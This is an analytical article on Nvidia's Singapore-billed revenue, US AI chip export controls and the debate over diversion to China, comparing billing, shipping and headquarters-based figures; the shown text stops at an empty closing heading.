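# Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore and the question of chip diversion to China

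## What Nvidia's Singapore figure counted

Nvidia, the American company whose chips do most of the world's AI computing, reports its revenue every quarter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Each report includes a table of revenue by location, which listed Singapore separately until July 2025. Singapore's share grew from about 9% of revenue in late 2022 to 22% in some later quarters, a large share for a city-state of some six million people. Over the same years, the United States was tightening its limits on the sale of AI chips to China. The two developments led lawmakers, journalists and analysts to ask whether restricted chips were reaching Chinese buyers through Singapore.

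Nvidia's Singapore figure counted revenue invoiced to customers with addresses in Singapore. Those addresses don't show where the chips went, so concluding that chips reached China requires further facts about deliveries, buyers and users.

### The export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for exports to China of chips above certain thresholds of computing power and of speed in exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's best data center products at the time, the A100 and H100, exceeded these thresholds. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections to other chips. In October 2023 the department changed the thresholds to cover those versions too. It also extended the licence requirement to about forty more countries, and to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they took delivery.

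Nvidia responded with the H20, a less capable chip made for China. In April 2025 the US government told the company that exports of the H20 to China needed a licence too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold inventory and purchase commitments, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to July 2025.

Singapore was not among the restricted countries. A company there could buy Nvidia's most capable chips without a licence as long as it had no Chinese parent and did not pass the chips to a forbidden destination or user. Passing them on this way is diversion, while moving goods through Singapore to a permitted destination is transshipment, which is legal. In January 2025 the US government published a rule that would have required licences worldwide for Nvidia's most popular data center products, but in May it said it would rescind the rule. Singapore's position changed only in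 November 2026, after Nvidia had stopped reporting the Singapore figure. New US rules then required licences for advanced chips bound for several Southeast Asian countries, and Nvidia told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Singapore and three of its neighbours, according to a Financial Times report summarized in AsiaOne's *Nvidia halts server shipments to Singapore and others* (2026).

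Whether these rules apply depends on the product, where it goes, who uses it and who owns the user, not on the address on the invoice. In the quarter to July 2025, for example, Nvidia sold no H20 chips to customers based in China, but it sold about $650 million worth to a customer outside China that Nvidia described as unrestricted.

### One order, four places

Suppose that an internet company in California wants $100 million of Nvidia chips and buys them through a purchasing subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia sends the invoice to the subsidiary. It delivers the chips to a contractor in Taiwan, who builds them into servers and ships the servers to the company's data center in Ohio. The order now has four places attached to it:

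| Place | In this example |
|---|---|
| Invoice address (billing location) | Singapore |
| Delivery address (shipping location) | Taiwan |
| Buyer's headquarters (headquarters location) | United States |
| End user's site | Ohio |

Nvidia's old table sorted revenue only by the customer's billing location. The whole $100 million would have gone into the Singapore line, even though none of the chips went to Singapore. Nvidia attached a warning to the table: "The end customer and shipping location may be different from our customer's billing location."

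The table would be the same if the contractor sent the servers to Malaysia instead, or if a dishonest intermediary sent them to Shenzhen. If the company moved its purchasing subsidiary from Singapore to Ireland, the Singapore line would fall by $100 million, even though every chip would still go to Ohio.

Cloud companies and other end users often buy from Nvidia's direct customers, which include server makers, distributors and system integrators, rather than from Nvidia itself. If the Californian company had ordered finished servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, Nvidia would have invoiced the manufacturer and recorded the sale under Taiwan, and the Californian company would not have appeared in the table.

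US accounting rules give a company some choice in how it assigns revenue to countries. After July 2025 Nvidia switched to assigning revenue by where the customer is headquartered, which would put the original order under the United States. John Reed Stark, a former SEC lawyer, pointed out in EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026) that this method does not show where the chips are either, though he agreed that the rules permit it.

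The Singapore total counted sales of all Nvidia products, including gaming cards, networking equipment and computers for cars, so an unknown part of it came from goods that the chip controls did not cover. Company-wide, data center processors and systems brought in $33.8 billion of the $46.7 billion in revenue in the quarter to July 2025.

### The figures

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday of January, so fiscal 2025 ended on 26 January 2025. The following figures show Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore.

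| Period | Billed to Singapore | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | $2.3 billion | 8% |
| Fiscal 2024 | $6.8 billion | 11% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $23.7 billion | 18% |
| Quarter to October 2022 | $536 million | 9% |
| Quarter to October 2023 | $2.7 billion | 15% |
| Quarter to October 2024 | $7.7 billion | 22% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $9.0 billion | 20% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | $10.156 billion | 22% |

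The yearly figures come from Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025. Published accounts differ on the first quarter in the table. KrASIA's *Singapore joins China and the US as a key AI player* gives $536 million, while a CNBC story carried by NBC Washington gives $562 million. The lower figure is probably right, because the CNBC story also gives growth of 404.1% to $2.7 billion a year later, which fits $536 million but not $562 million. For the quarter to April 2025, subtracting the second quarter from the half-year total of $19.173 billion in Nvidia's July filing leaves $9.017 billion. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to April gives total revenue of $44.062 billion.

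Much of this growth reflected Nvidia's overall growth. Between the quarter to October 2022 and the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia's total revenue rose about eightfold, while revenue billed to Singapore rose about nineteenfold. If Singapore had kept its 9% share, its figure for the final quarter would have been roughly $4.2 billion. The other $5.9 billion or so needs another explanation, such as more customers invoicing through Singapore, faster growth among those who already did, or illicit activity such as diversion to China.

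Singapore's share of revenue did not rise steadily either. In the four quarters of fiscal 2025 it was roughly 16%, 19%, 22% and 16%, and the final drop came while Nvidia's total revenue was still climbing. Swings of this size would be expected if a few very large buyers accounted for most of the Singapore billings. Two direct customers made up 39% of Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter to July 2025, though Nvidia did not name them or give their billing locations. If one customer that large changed where it received its invoices, the Singapore share could move by several points.

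At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, senators asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, about the 22% figure. He replied, "It has never been 22 percent," according to IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* (2026). This is wrong as a statement about billing location, since Nvidia printed the percentage in a footnote to its own table. Huang also told the senators that Nvidia does not ship much product to Singapore for final use. He seems to have been talking about where the goods went, while the senators were asking about the figure in the filing.

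### Why customers take their invoices in Singapore

The figure first drew wide attention in November 2023, when it reached 15%. Many readers took it as a measure of local demand. DatacenterDynamics' *15% of Nvidia's Q3 revenue came from Singapore* opened with the statement that Nvidia was shipping a surprising amount of its products there. Analysts at Maybank and Citi, quoted in the CNBC story, pointed to Singapore's data centers and to specialized cloud companies building in the region.

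Nvidia's staff gave a different account, according to The Edge Singapore. They said the 15% was a share of billings, not shipments, and that some regional and global companies with several layers of subsidiaries have their headquarters in Singapore, so the transactions are billed there. Nvidia later stated more briefly in its filings that "Customers use Singapore to centralize invoicing" and that the products almost always go elsewhere.

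Centralized invoicing is an ordinary arrangement. A group with operations in a dozen countries sets up one company to negotiate with suppliers, place orders and pay the bills, and that company resells or assigns the equipment to its affiliates. The group gets one contract and one credit line, and can bargain over its whole volume at once. These advantages explain why the invoices go to one place but not why that place is Singapore, which Nvidia's footnote doesn't explain either.

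At the December 2026 hearing, Huang told the senators that technology companies put their billing and procurement entities in Singapore because of its "beneficial tax treaties" with many countries in the area. Such treaties divide the right to tax cross-border income, and they often reduce the tax that a country withholds from interest, royalties or similar payments going abroad. They could save money for a group that buys servers in Singapore and then finances them or charges for their use in other Asian countries. The explanation fits less well for servers bound for American data centers, which Huang described as a large part of the total, because Singapore and the United States had no general income-tax treaty in these years. A company might still run all its purchasing through an office that it had set up for its Asian business, but the treaties would then explain only why the office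 was in Singapore.

Any further explanation is inference. Singapore's headline corporate tax rate is 17%, against a US federal rate of 21%, and the government offers lower rates to some companies that base regional or trading operations there. Its sales tax generally does not apply to goods that a local company buys and resells without bringing them into the country. These are plausible reasons to put a purchasing subsidiary in Singapore, though Nvidia has not cited them. The port and airport, which are also mentioned, are a weaker explanation. They cannot be the main reason for sending the invoice there if the goods almost never pass through Singapore. An office there would, however, be in roughly the same time zone as the Asian factories that make and assemble the hardware.

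Nvidia does not name the customers behind the line, so outsiders cannot test any of these reasons against particular buyers.

### The seller's own accounts

Nvidia also has a subsidiary in Singapore, Nvidia Singapore Pte Ltd, and people have confused its accounts with the billing figure, which is based on the buyer's address. The company dates from May 2000. EMIS's business database entry, *Nvidia Singapore Pte Ltd*, classes it as a wholesaler of electronic parts and estimates that it has more than fifty staff. The blogger kakashiii111 noted in *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship* that it was one of only three subsidiaries Nvidia listed as significant in January 2025.

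In November 2026 the Financial Times reported on the subsidiary's accounts for the year to January 2026. Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026) reproduces a long extract. The subsidiary booked revenue of $117.8 billion, of which $13.6 billion came from sales to another Nvidia company. The other $104 billion or so came from outside customers and was 72% more than the year before. The Financial Times described this business as one that "used to show up" in Nvidia's geographic results, and Slashdot's summary described the change of reporting basis as "obscuring" it. A reader could easily conclude that the Singapore line had jumped from $23.7 billion to $104 billion once Nvidia stopped publishing it.

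That conclusion is mistaken, as the figures in the same extract show. If the subsidiary's outside sales rose 72% to $104 billion, they were already about $60 billion in the year to January 2025. Nvidia was still publishing the Singapore line and the basis for it that year, and its table put $23.7 billion under Singapore. The subsidiary's outside sales were about two and a half times that amount, so they cannot be a continuation of the Singapore line. They went from about 46% to about 48% of Nvidia's total revenue, so most of the 72% growth came from the growth of Nvidia as a whole.

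The gap arises because the table sorted sales by the customer's billing address, while the subsidiary's accounts cover sales made by the Singapore company. When Nvidia Singapore sells to a server maker in Taiwan, the sale counts in the subsidiary's revenue but belonged in the Taiwan line of the old table. When a different Nvidia company sells to a customer with a Singapore billing address, the sale belonged in the table's Singapore line but doesn't count in the subsidiary's revenue. The two totals partly overlap, but neither set of accounts shows by how much. The Financial Times blurred the distinction further by writing that customers used "the Singapore office" to centralize invoicing, whereas Nvidia's footnote refers to customers using Singapore and doesn't mention an Nvidia office.

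The Singapore subsidiary made a profit of $53 million on $117.8 billion of revenue, or about 45 cents on every $1,000. Nvidia as a whole earned $31.2 billion before tax on $46.7 billion of revenue in the quarter to July 2025 alone. Other Nvidia companies must therefore have earned almost all the profit on the goods that passed through the subsidiary's books, presumably because it buys the goods from them for almost the same price at which it sells them.

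As the Financial Times also observed, this makes it unlikely that Nvidia books sales in Singapore to save tax on its profits. Even if Singapore had not taxed the $53 million and the United States would have taxed it at the full 21%, Nvidia would have saved about $11 million. Its income tax expense for the first half of fiscal 2026 was $7.9 billion. Huang's treaty explanation may still be right about the customers, whose tax position does not depend on what Nvidia's subsidiary earns.

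In a letter to Nvidia dated 2 December 2026, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked whether the company's tax reporting indicated, or should have indicated, that it was actually earning its Singapore revenue elsewhere, including in China. They cited the $23 billion billed to Singapore, but that figure doesn't measure what Nvidia earned there for tax purposes. The subsidiary's accounts come closer to doing so, and they show very little profit in Singapore. To answer the senators, Nvidia would have to show which of its companies recorded the rest of the profit and in which countries it paid tax on it.

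## How the figure was read as diversion, and the replies

The argument that Singapore's billings pointed to diversion has four steps:

1. Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue rose after the United States began restricting AI chip exports to China in October 2022.
2. Singapore is too small to use so many chips itself.
3. Nvidia said in its own filings that most of the goods went somewhere else.
4. Some of them may therefore have gone to China.

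Some people who made this argument called for tighter controls on a risky route, while others wrote as if the smuggling had already been proven.

### Early suspicions

By December 2023, the blogger kakashiii111 was posting about Nvidia's Singapore billings. The blogger suspected that the chips were going elsewhere, though many readers took the billings as a sign of local demand, and later called Singapore "the global rerouting hotspot". The blogger says that questions about the billings led Nvidia to add a note to its report for the first quarter of 2024, explaining that Singapore was a billing location and that the goods went to other countries.

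In June 2025 kakashiii111 estimated that Chinese companies had bought at least $1 billion of H20 chips through Singapore subsidiaries in the quarter to April. The estimate was based on a jump of about $3 billion in Singapore billings from the quarter before, twice the usual increase. But billings had fallen in that earlier quarter, and in the April quarter they were only $1.3 billion higher than six months before, so the jump looks more like a recovery than new demand. Even if the estimate were right, it wouldn't show diversion, because Nvidia could generally sell the H20 to Chinese companies without a licence until April 2025.

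### DeepSeek and the January 2025 letter

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that matched comparable American models in some respects. Many people in Washington wanted to know how DeepSeek had obtained its chips. Singapore was an obvious place to look because it had become the second-largest line in Nvidia's revenue table. *Nvidia's unofficial exports to China face scrutiny after arrest of silicon smugglers* (2025), a CNBC story published by NBC Miami, said that rise had already "fueled widespread speculation" about chips reaching China.

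White House and FBI officials were soon trying to find out whether DeepSeek had bought banned chips through intermediaries in Singapore, according to Bloomberg's *US probing if DeepSeek got Nvidia chips from firms in Singapore*, which relied on unnamed sources. DeepSeek's researchers had written that they trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. DeepSeek could have bought them legally before the October 2023 rules.

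At his confirmation hearing on 29 January 2025, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia's chips and "found their ways around" the controls, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025). He called the idea that DeepSeek had acted entirely above board "nonsense", according to The Washington Times (2025). He did not mention Singapore in these remarks.

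On the same day, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to Michael Waltz, the national security adviser (House Select Committee on China, 2025). They asked the government to consider restricting the H20, to keep Chinese AI systems out of federal procurement, and to strengthen controls on shipments through countries with a high risk of diversion. They gave Singapore as an example and wanted "strict licensing requirements" for such countries unless they showed a willingness to crack down on Chinese transshipment.

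Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote that DeepSeek had made extensive use of the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall outside the controls. By their account, much of DeepSeek's supply could have been legal when DeepSeek bought it. They did not write that chips billed to Singapore had reached DeepSeek or anyone else in China.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley took a similar view in a February letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published. They called DeepSeek "an export control failure" and blamed the Commerce Department for closing a loophole too slowly. They said only that DeepSeek might have used the more advanced H100.

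### One sentence, two readings

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi cited Nvidia's report for the quarter to 27 October 2024 as the source of the 22% figure. In one sentence of that report, Nvidia wrote that "most shipments associated with Singapore revenue were to locations other than Singapore" and that shipments to Singapore were "insignificant".

The two lawmakers treated this disclosure as grounds for suspicion. They wrote that Singapore made up 22% of revenue "despite" Nvidia revealing that most shipments ultimately went to users elsewhere. If the buyers in Singapore were not the users, someone had to establish who the users were.

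An Nvidia spokesperson replied on 29 January that the Singapore revenue "does not indicate diversion to China", according to The Star's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs, Singapore laws, says ministry* (2025). The spokesperson explained that Nvidia's filings show where it bills its customers, not where it sends the goods, and that many customers used business entities in Singapore to buy "products destined for the US and the West". Three days later, Singapore's trade ministry quoted the sentence from the filing in its own defence and repeated Nvidia's statement that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained export-controlled products from Singapore.

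The sentence supports both uses because it rules out only one destination, Singapore. Goods that went "elsewhere" could have gone to the United States or to China.

The lawmakers' version still differs from Nvidia's in two important ways. They left out Nvidia's statement that shipments to Singapore were insignificant. That statement undercuts their complaint about transshipment through Singapore, because goods can't be transshipped through a country they never enter. They also wrote about where the shipments "ultimately" went and about "users", whereas Nvidia had described only where it shipped the goods.

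That distinction also limits Nvidia's reply. Its filing supports the claim that the goods were not delivered to Singapore. But the sentence in the filing does not establish that they were destined for the West, which depends on customers' plans.

### The committee's April 2025 report

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), and sent Nvidia a list of questions. The report's executive summary says that DeepSeek's model "appears" to run on advanced Nvidia chips and that the company "reportedly" uses tens of thousands that "are currently restricted" from export to China. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), put the number at more than 60,000 and said that DeepSeek "may have" obtained them by getting around the controls. Nine days later, the committee dropped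 these qualifiers in its newsletter, *The Select* (2025), and told readers the report had revealed that chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek.

The number came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. Shilov's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* breaks it down into 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. The word "currently" matters because Nvidia could sell the A100, H800 and H20 in China until successive rules covered them. Up to 50,000 of the 60,000 chips could therefore have been legal purchases, depending on when DeepSeek bought them. The 10,000 H100s are harder to explain, because that chip was only just reaching the market when the first controls took effect. Even if DeepSeek obtained them illegally, the breakdown does not connect them to Singapore.

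The link to Singapore came from Nvidia's revenue table. Shilov writes that investigators grew suspicious because "shipments to Singapore" had risen from 5% in the middle of fiscal 2023 to 18% in fiscal 2025. But the 18% is Singapore's share of billings, and Nvidia had reported in February that shipments there were below 2%.

The committee, by contrast, asked for the right evidence. According to Claims Journal (2025), Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked Nvidia about customers in 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, and gave it until 30 April to reply. Shilov reports that they wanted each customer's name, the end user, the types and numbers of chips, the dates of sale and the stated final destination. This information could show which customers were behind the Singapore invoices and where they said the chips were going. Checking whether they were telling the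 truth would require inspections or shipping records.

In a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on China used documents it had obtained from Nvidia to describe the company's support for DeepSeek in improving R1. That support is evidence about the two companies' relationship, but it doesn't show how any chips arrived.

Nvidia's public reply in April went further than its January statement, which had denied only that the Singapore revenue indicated diversion. The company now said that the revenue reflected billing addresses, "often for subsidiaries of our U.S. customers", and that the products were "shipped to other locations, including the United States and Taiwan, not to China". If the April statement is accurate, it rules out direct deliveries to China, including the H20 sales that kakashiii111 suspected, but not a later transfer by a buyer, a server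 maker or a reseller.

### How much Nvidia delivered to Singapore

Two official figures for deliveries appeared in February 2025. Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, gave the first to Parliament on 18 February. He said the government's checks so far indicated that physical deliveries to Singapore of products sold by Nvidia made up less than 1% of the company's overall revenue. Major enterprises and the government were using most of these products in Singapore, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025). The ministry understood that the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore entities "did not involve physical shipments into Singapore".

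In Singapore's parliament, Jamus Lim, an opposition member, pointed out that Singapore accounted for about 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest filing. He considered this legitimate accounting, not fraud, but said the headline number was inviting commercial action against Singapore. Tan replied that 22% of Nvidia's third-quarter revenue was billed to Singapore, but products delivered there accounted for less than 1% (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*, 2025). *Singapore buys only small amount of Nvidia chips, official says* (Gao and Heijmans, 2025) gives the quarter as August to October 2024. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, added that the local users included hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies.

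The ministers also responded to the lawmakers' demand for a crackdown, saying that Singapore has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls but would investigate companies that used deception to evade them.

Nvidia published the second figure in its annual report, signed on 26 February: "Shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of fiscal year 2025 total revenue." Until then it had called the shipments only "insignificant".

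Tan's percentage and Nvidia's are consistent with each other. Tan's covers one quarter and Nvidia's covers the whole year to 26 January 2025, which includes that quarter. Both are upper limits, and both are shares of Nvidia's worldwide revenue. They convert into dollars as follows:

| | August to October 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's total revenue | $35.1 billion | $130.5 billion |
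| Billed to Singapore | $7.7 billion | $23.7 billion |
| Delivered to Singapore | under 1%, or $0.35 billion | under 2%, or $2.6 billion |
| Billed to Singapore but delivered elsewhere | at least $7.3 billion | at least $21 billion |

The last row is a minimum. If some of the goods delivered to Singapore were billed to customers in other countries, then more of the Singapore billings were for goods delivered elsewhere.

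The CNBC story carried by NBC Miami puts the year's deliveries at about $473 million, which understates Nvidia's limit. That amount is 2% of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore, but Nvidia's percentage referred to its total revenue, so the correct upper limit is more than five times as high.

### What remains of the argument

The delivery figures disprove the claim that Nvidia shipped a fifth of its products to Singapore and that someone there sent them on. They also disprove the innocent explanation some analysts gave in 2023, that Singapore's own data centers were using the chips.

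They are less conclusive about chips that reached Singapore inside other companies' products. If Nvidia sends chips to a server maker in Taiwan, which then ships finished machines to Singapore, Nvidia's shipping location is still Taiwan. This route matters because the servers in the fraud case Singapore brought in February 2025 came from Dell and Super Micro. Tan's statement that the remaining billings involved no shipments into Singapore might cover such machines, but he did not explain what the government had checked. The statement would not cover servers whose chips Nvidia had billed to another country.

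There is a larger gap in what is known about the $21 billion or more of goods that Nvidia delivered outside Singapore. Singapore's customs officers would not normally see goods that never enter the country, so the government could say little about where these went. Nvidia named the United States and Taiwan as destinations but did not publish amounts for either. A dishonest buyer could be invoiced in Singapore, have servers delivered to a permitted country and then send them to China, and both delivery figures would still be accurate.

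Even the small share delivered to Singapore could include many chips. At $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, $2.6 billion would buy about 87,000 chips, and at $40,000 it would buy 65,000. The real number must be lower, because the $2.6 billion is a ceiling and the deliveries probably included products other than AI chips. Tan said the goods were used "mainly" by local enterprises and government agencies, which is evidence that most were not diverted. His statement doesn't rule out diversion of the rest, and even a tenth of the ceiling would buy more than 8,000 chips at $30,000 each.

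The timing of Singapore's rise is weak evidence for diversion, because the AI boom began at almost the same time as the export controls and changed other places' shares of Nvidia's revenue too. Singapore's share rose from 8% in fiscal 2023 to 18% in fiscal 2025, while the share billed to China, including Hong Kong, fell from 21% to 13%. The two changes are close in size, which might suggest that Chinese demand had moved to Singapore. But over the same two years, Taiwan's share fell by more, from 26% to 16%, and the share billed to the United States rose from 31% to 47%.

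Diversion on the scale that the committee suspected would also not be visible in the table. At $30,000 each, the 10,000 H100s that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek would have cost $300 million. If a Singapore intermediary had bought all of them in fiscal 2025, the order would have raised Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue from 18.0% to 18.1%, and Nvidia would have reported 18% either way.

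## Sorting the same revenue by customers' headquarters

In 2025 Nvidia published two pieces of evidence about who was buying through Singapore, which delivery figures can't establish. In August it disclosed how much of one category of Singapore revenue came from American customers, and in November it re-sorted its whole revenue table by the country where each customer is headquartered.

### The 99% footnote

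In its filing for the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia said that more than 99% of the "controlled Data Center compute" revenue billed to Singapore came from orders by "U.S.-based customers". The statement covered both that quarter and the half-year, roughly February to July 2025. It did not cover other kinds of revenue billed to Singapore.

"Controlled" refers to products that fall under US export classification 3A090.a, which covers chips, or 4A090.a, which covers computers and boards containing those chips. A chip falls under 3A090.a if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Total processing performance is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square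 millimetres.

The H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is 296 × 8, or 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. It therefore falls outside 3A090.a, while the H100's total processing performance of about 15,800 is far above the limit. The US government imposed the H20's April 2025 licence requirement by notifying Nvidia directly, without changing these limits. The footnote therefore left out the H20 even after the chip needed a licence for China.

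It also left out networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately from compute, and gaming cards. A few of the fastest gaming cards exceed 4,800, but Nvidia doesn't count them as data center products.

Nvidia did not say how much controlled compute it had billed to Singapore, but the amount could not have been more than the $19.2 billion it billed there in total in the half-year. If all of that had been controlled compute, customers outside the "US-based" group would have ordered less than $192 million of it, or about 6,400 chips at $30,000 each. The actual maximum is lower, because some of the $19.2 billion was presumably for other products.

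This limit depends on what "US-based customers" means, and Nvidia did not define the phrase in the footnote. Its direct customers include distributors and server makers, so an American customer's order may be for resale. Dell and Super Micro, whose servers are at the centre of Singapore's 2025 fraud case, are both American companies. An order that either placed through a Singapore office could count towards the 99%, regardless of who eventually received the servers.

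The phrase might also cover the American subsidiary of a foreign company, since a seller could reasonably describe such a subsidiary as US-based. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company under US investigation, was created in 2023 and quickly bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips. It bought most of them through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times report. Nvidia may or may not have billed any of those chips to Singapore.

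### The move to headquarters location

Nvidia's next quarterly filing, dated 19 November 2025, had no Singapore line. The new table listed the United States, Taiwan, China (including Hong Kong), and "Other", so any customer headquartered in Singapore fell under "Other".

Nvidia explained in a note to the table that billing location had "often reflected a customer's centralized invoicing location", although the products almost always went elsewhere. The company believed that headquarters location gave "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". It also recast earlier periods on the new basis, so the same sales can be compared under both methods.

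Nvidia specified in its August 2026 filing that this breakdown uses the headquarters of its direct customers. When an American cloud company buys servers from a Taiwanese company, the revenue from the Nvidia chips inside them therefore still counts under Taiwan.

### The same half-year on both bases

The half-year to July 2025 is the last period for which Nvidia published figures by billing location. The headquarters figures below for that half-year are the nine-month totals in the November filing minus the third-quarter figures. Nvidia published the same half-year figures in August 2026.

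| Half-year to July 2025, $ billions | By billing location | By headquarters location | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44.2 | 58.6 | +14.4 |
| Taiwan | 15.7 | 16.6 | +0.9 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 8.3 | 13.6 | +5.4 |
| Singapore and other | 22.6 | 2.0 | −20.6 |
| Total | 90.8 | 90.8 | |

(The changes use unrounded figures.)

About 70% of the $20.6 billion that left "Singapore and other" went to the United States, 26% to China and 4% to Taiwan. These are net movements. If an American company's Shanghai subsidiary was invoiced there, for example, the revenue from those invoices moved from the China line to the US line, partly cancelling movements the other way. The table also combines Singapore with the old "Other" line, so the percentages do not describe Singapore's customers alone.

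However, at least $17.1 billion of the $19.2 billion Nvidia billed to Singapore in the half-year must have come from companies headquartered in the United States, Taiwan or China. Customers headquartered elsewhere accounted for only $2.0 billion of Nvidia's total revenue in that period, which is the most they could have contributed to the Singapore figure.

Independent Singapore companies together bought at most $2.0 billion directly from Nvidia, so they can't have bought most of these goods that way and passed them on, as one version of the diversion theory holds. They could still have bought them from server makers or distributors, in which case the table would list the revenue under the server maker's or distributor's headquarters.

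The two quarters of the half-year look quite different:

| Change on moving to headquarters, $ billions | Quarter to April 2025 | Quarter to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +4.9 | +9.4 |
| Taiwan | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| China, including Hong Kong | +4.1 | +1.2 |
| Singapore and other | −9.6 | −11.0 |

Sorting by headquarters raises the US total for the July quarter by almost as much as the $10.2 billion billed to Singapore. That fits Nvidia's claim about American customers, and suggests that most of them were headquartered in the United States rather than just having an office there. For the April quarter, it raises the US total by little more than half of the $9.0 billion billed to Singapore, and China's total by nearly as much as the US total.

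Sorting Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue by customers' headquarters instead of billing location reduces "Singapore and other" from $31.6 billion to $4.4 billion. It raises the US total from $61.3 billion to $77.5 billion, China's from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion, and Taiwan's from $20.6 billion to $23.6 billion. The recast figures are in *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's fiscal 2026 accounts.

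### Chinese companies billed outside China

The increase in the China line is the part of the recast most relevant to diversion. Companies headquartered in China bought $13.6 billion of Nvidia products in the half-year, but Nvidia billed only $8.3 billion to addresses in China. Even if every invoice sent to China went to a Chinese company, Nvidia must have billed at least $5.4 billion of Chinese companies' purchases somewhere else. The same subtraction gives a minimum for other periods:

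| $ billions | Billed in China | Bought by China-headquartered customers | Minimum billed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 2.0 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 17.1 | 25.0 | 7.9 |
| Quarter to April 2025 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Quarter to July 2025 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

Offshore billing by Chinese companies therefore grew quickly in fiscal 2025, both in dollars and as a share of their purchases. The old table did not show this growth. It put China's share of Nvidia's revenue that year at 13%, but the share is 19% when revenue is sorted by customers' headquarters.

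Nvidia probably billed some of this revenue to Singapore, but it has not published how much. The old "Other" line held only $3.4 billion in the half-year, so Nvidia must have invoiced at least $1.9 billion of the $5.4 billion to Singapore, Taiwan or the United States. Singapore is the most likely of the three, given what Nvidia has said about centralized invoicing there, but the figures would also fit if Chinese companies had used American or Taiwanese subsidiaries.

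The only public estimate for Singapore alone comes from the blogger kakashiii111, who put H20 purchases by Chinese companies' Singapore subsidiaries at $1 billion or more in the quarter to April. The blogger's method was weak, but the recast figures, published months later, are easily large enough to include that amount. They also show that the minimum billed outside China fell by $2.9 billion in the following quarter, when Nvidia sold no H20 chips to customers based in China. That drop would be expected if much of the April figure had been H20 sales, but it could also reflect lower Chinese purchases of other products.

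Sales like these would not contradict the 99% footnote, because the footnote's definition excludes the H20. They would be harder to reconcile with Nvidia's April statement that goods billed to Singapore did not ship to China, unless Nvidia delivered the chips to server makers or data centers outside China.

Revenue figures sorted by customers' headquarters would not show diversion either. Besides the H20, which was still legal to buy, Chinese companies could lawfully buy most of Nvidia's gaming and networking products, and could use permitted products in data centers abroad. A Chinese computer maker such as Lenovo also buys Nvidia chips for machines it sells worldwide. For the more capable chips, however, the October 2023 rules also covered Chinese-owned companies abroad.

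Nvidia is unlikely to sell controlled chips without a licence to a customer it has identified as Chinese. An intermediary trying to evade the rules would therefore present itself as a Singaporean, Malaysian or American company, or buy from one. Nvidia would then record the sale under a country other than China, whether it sorted revenue by billing location or by customers' headquarters.

The China line in the table doesn't show which products Nvidia sold or where it delivered them. In the quarter to July 2026, China-headquartered customers bought $7.9 billion of Nvidia products. Nvidia reported that its licensed shipments of the H200, a more capable chip than the H20, to customers in China made up less than 1% of data center revenue, or under $0.9 billion. That leaves about $7 billion of other sales. Nvidia's worldwide sales outside its data center business, including gaming cards and car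 computers, came to only $7.2 billion. Unless Chinese companies bought nearly all of those goods, they must also have bought other data center products.

### The dispute over the timing

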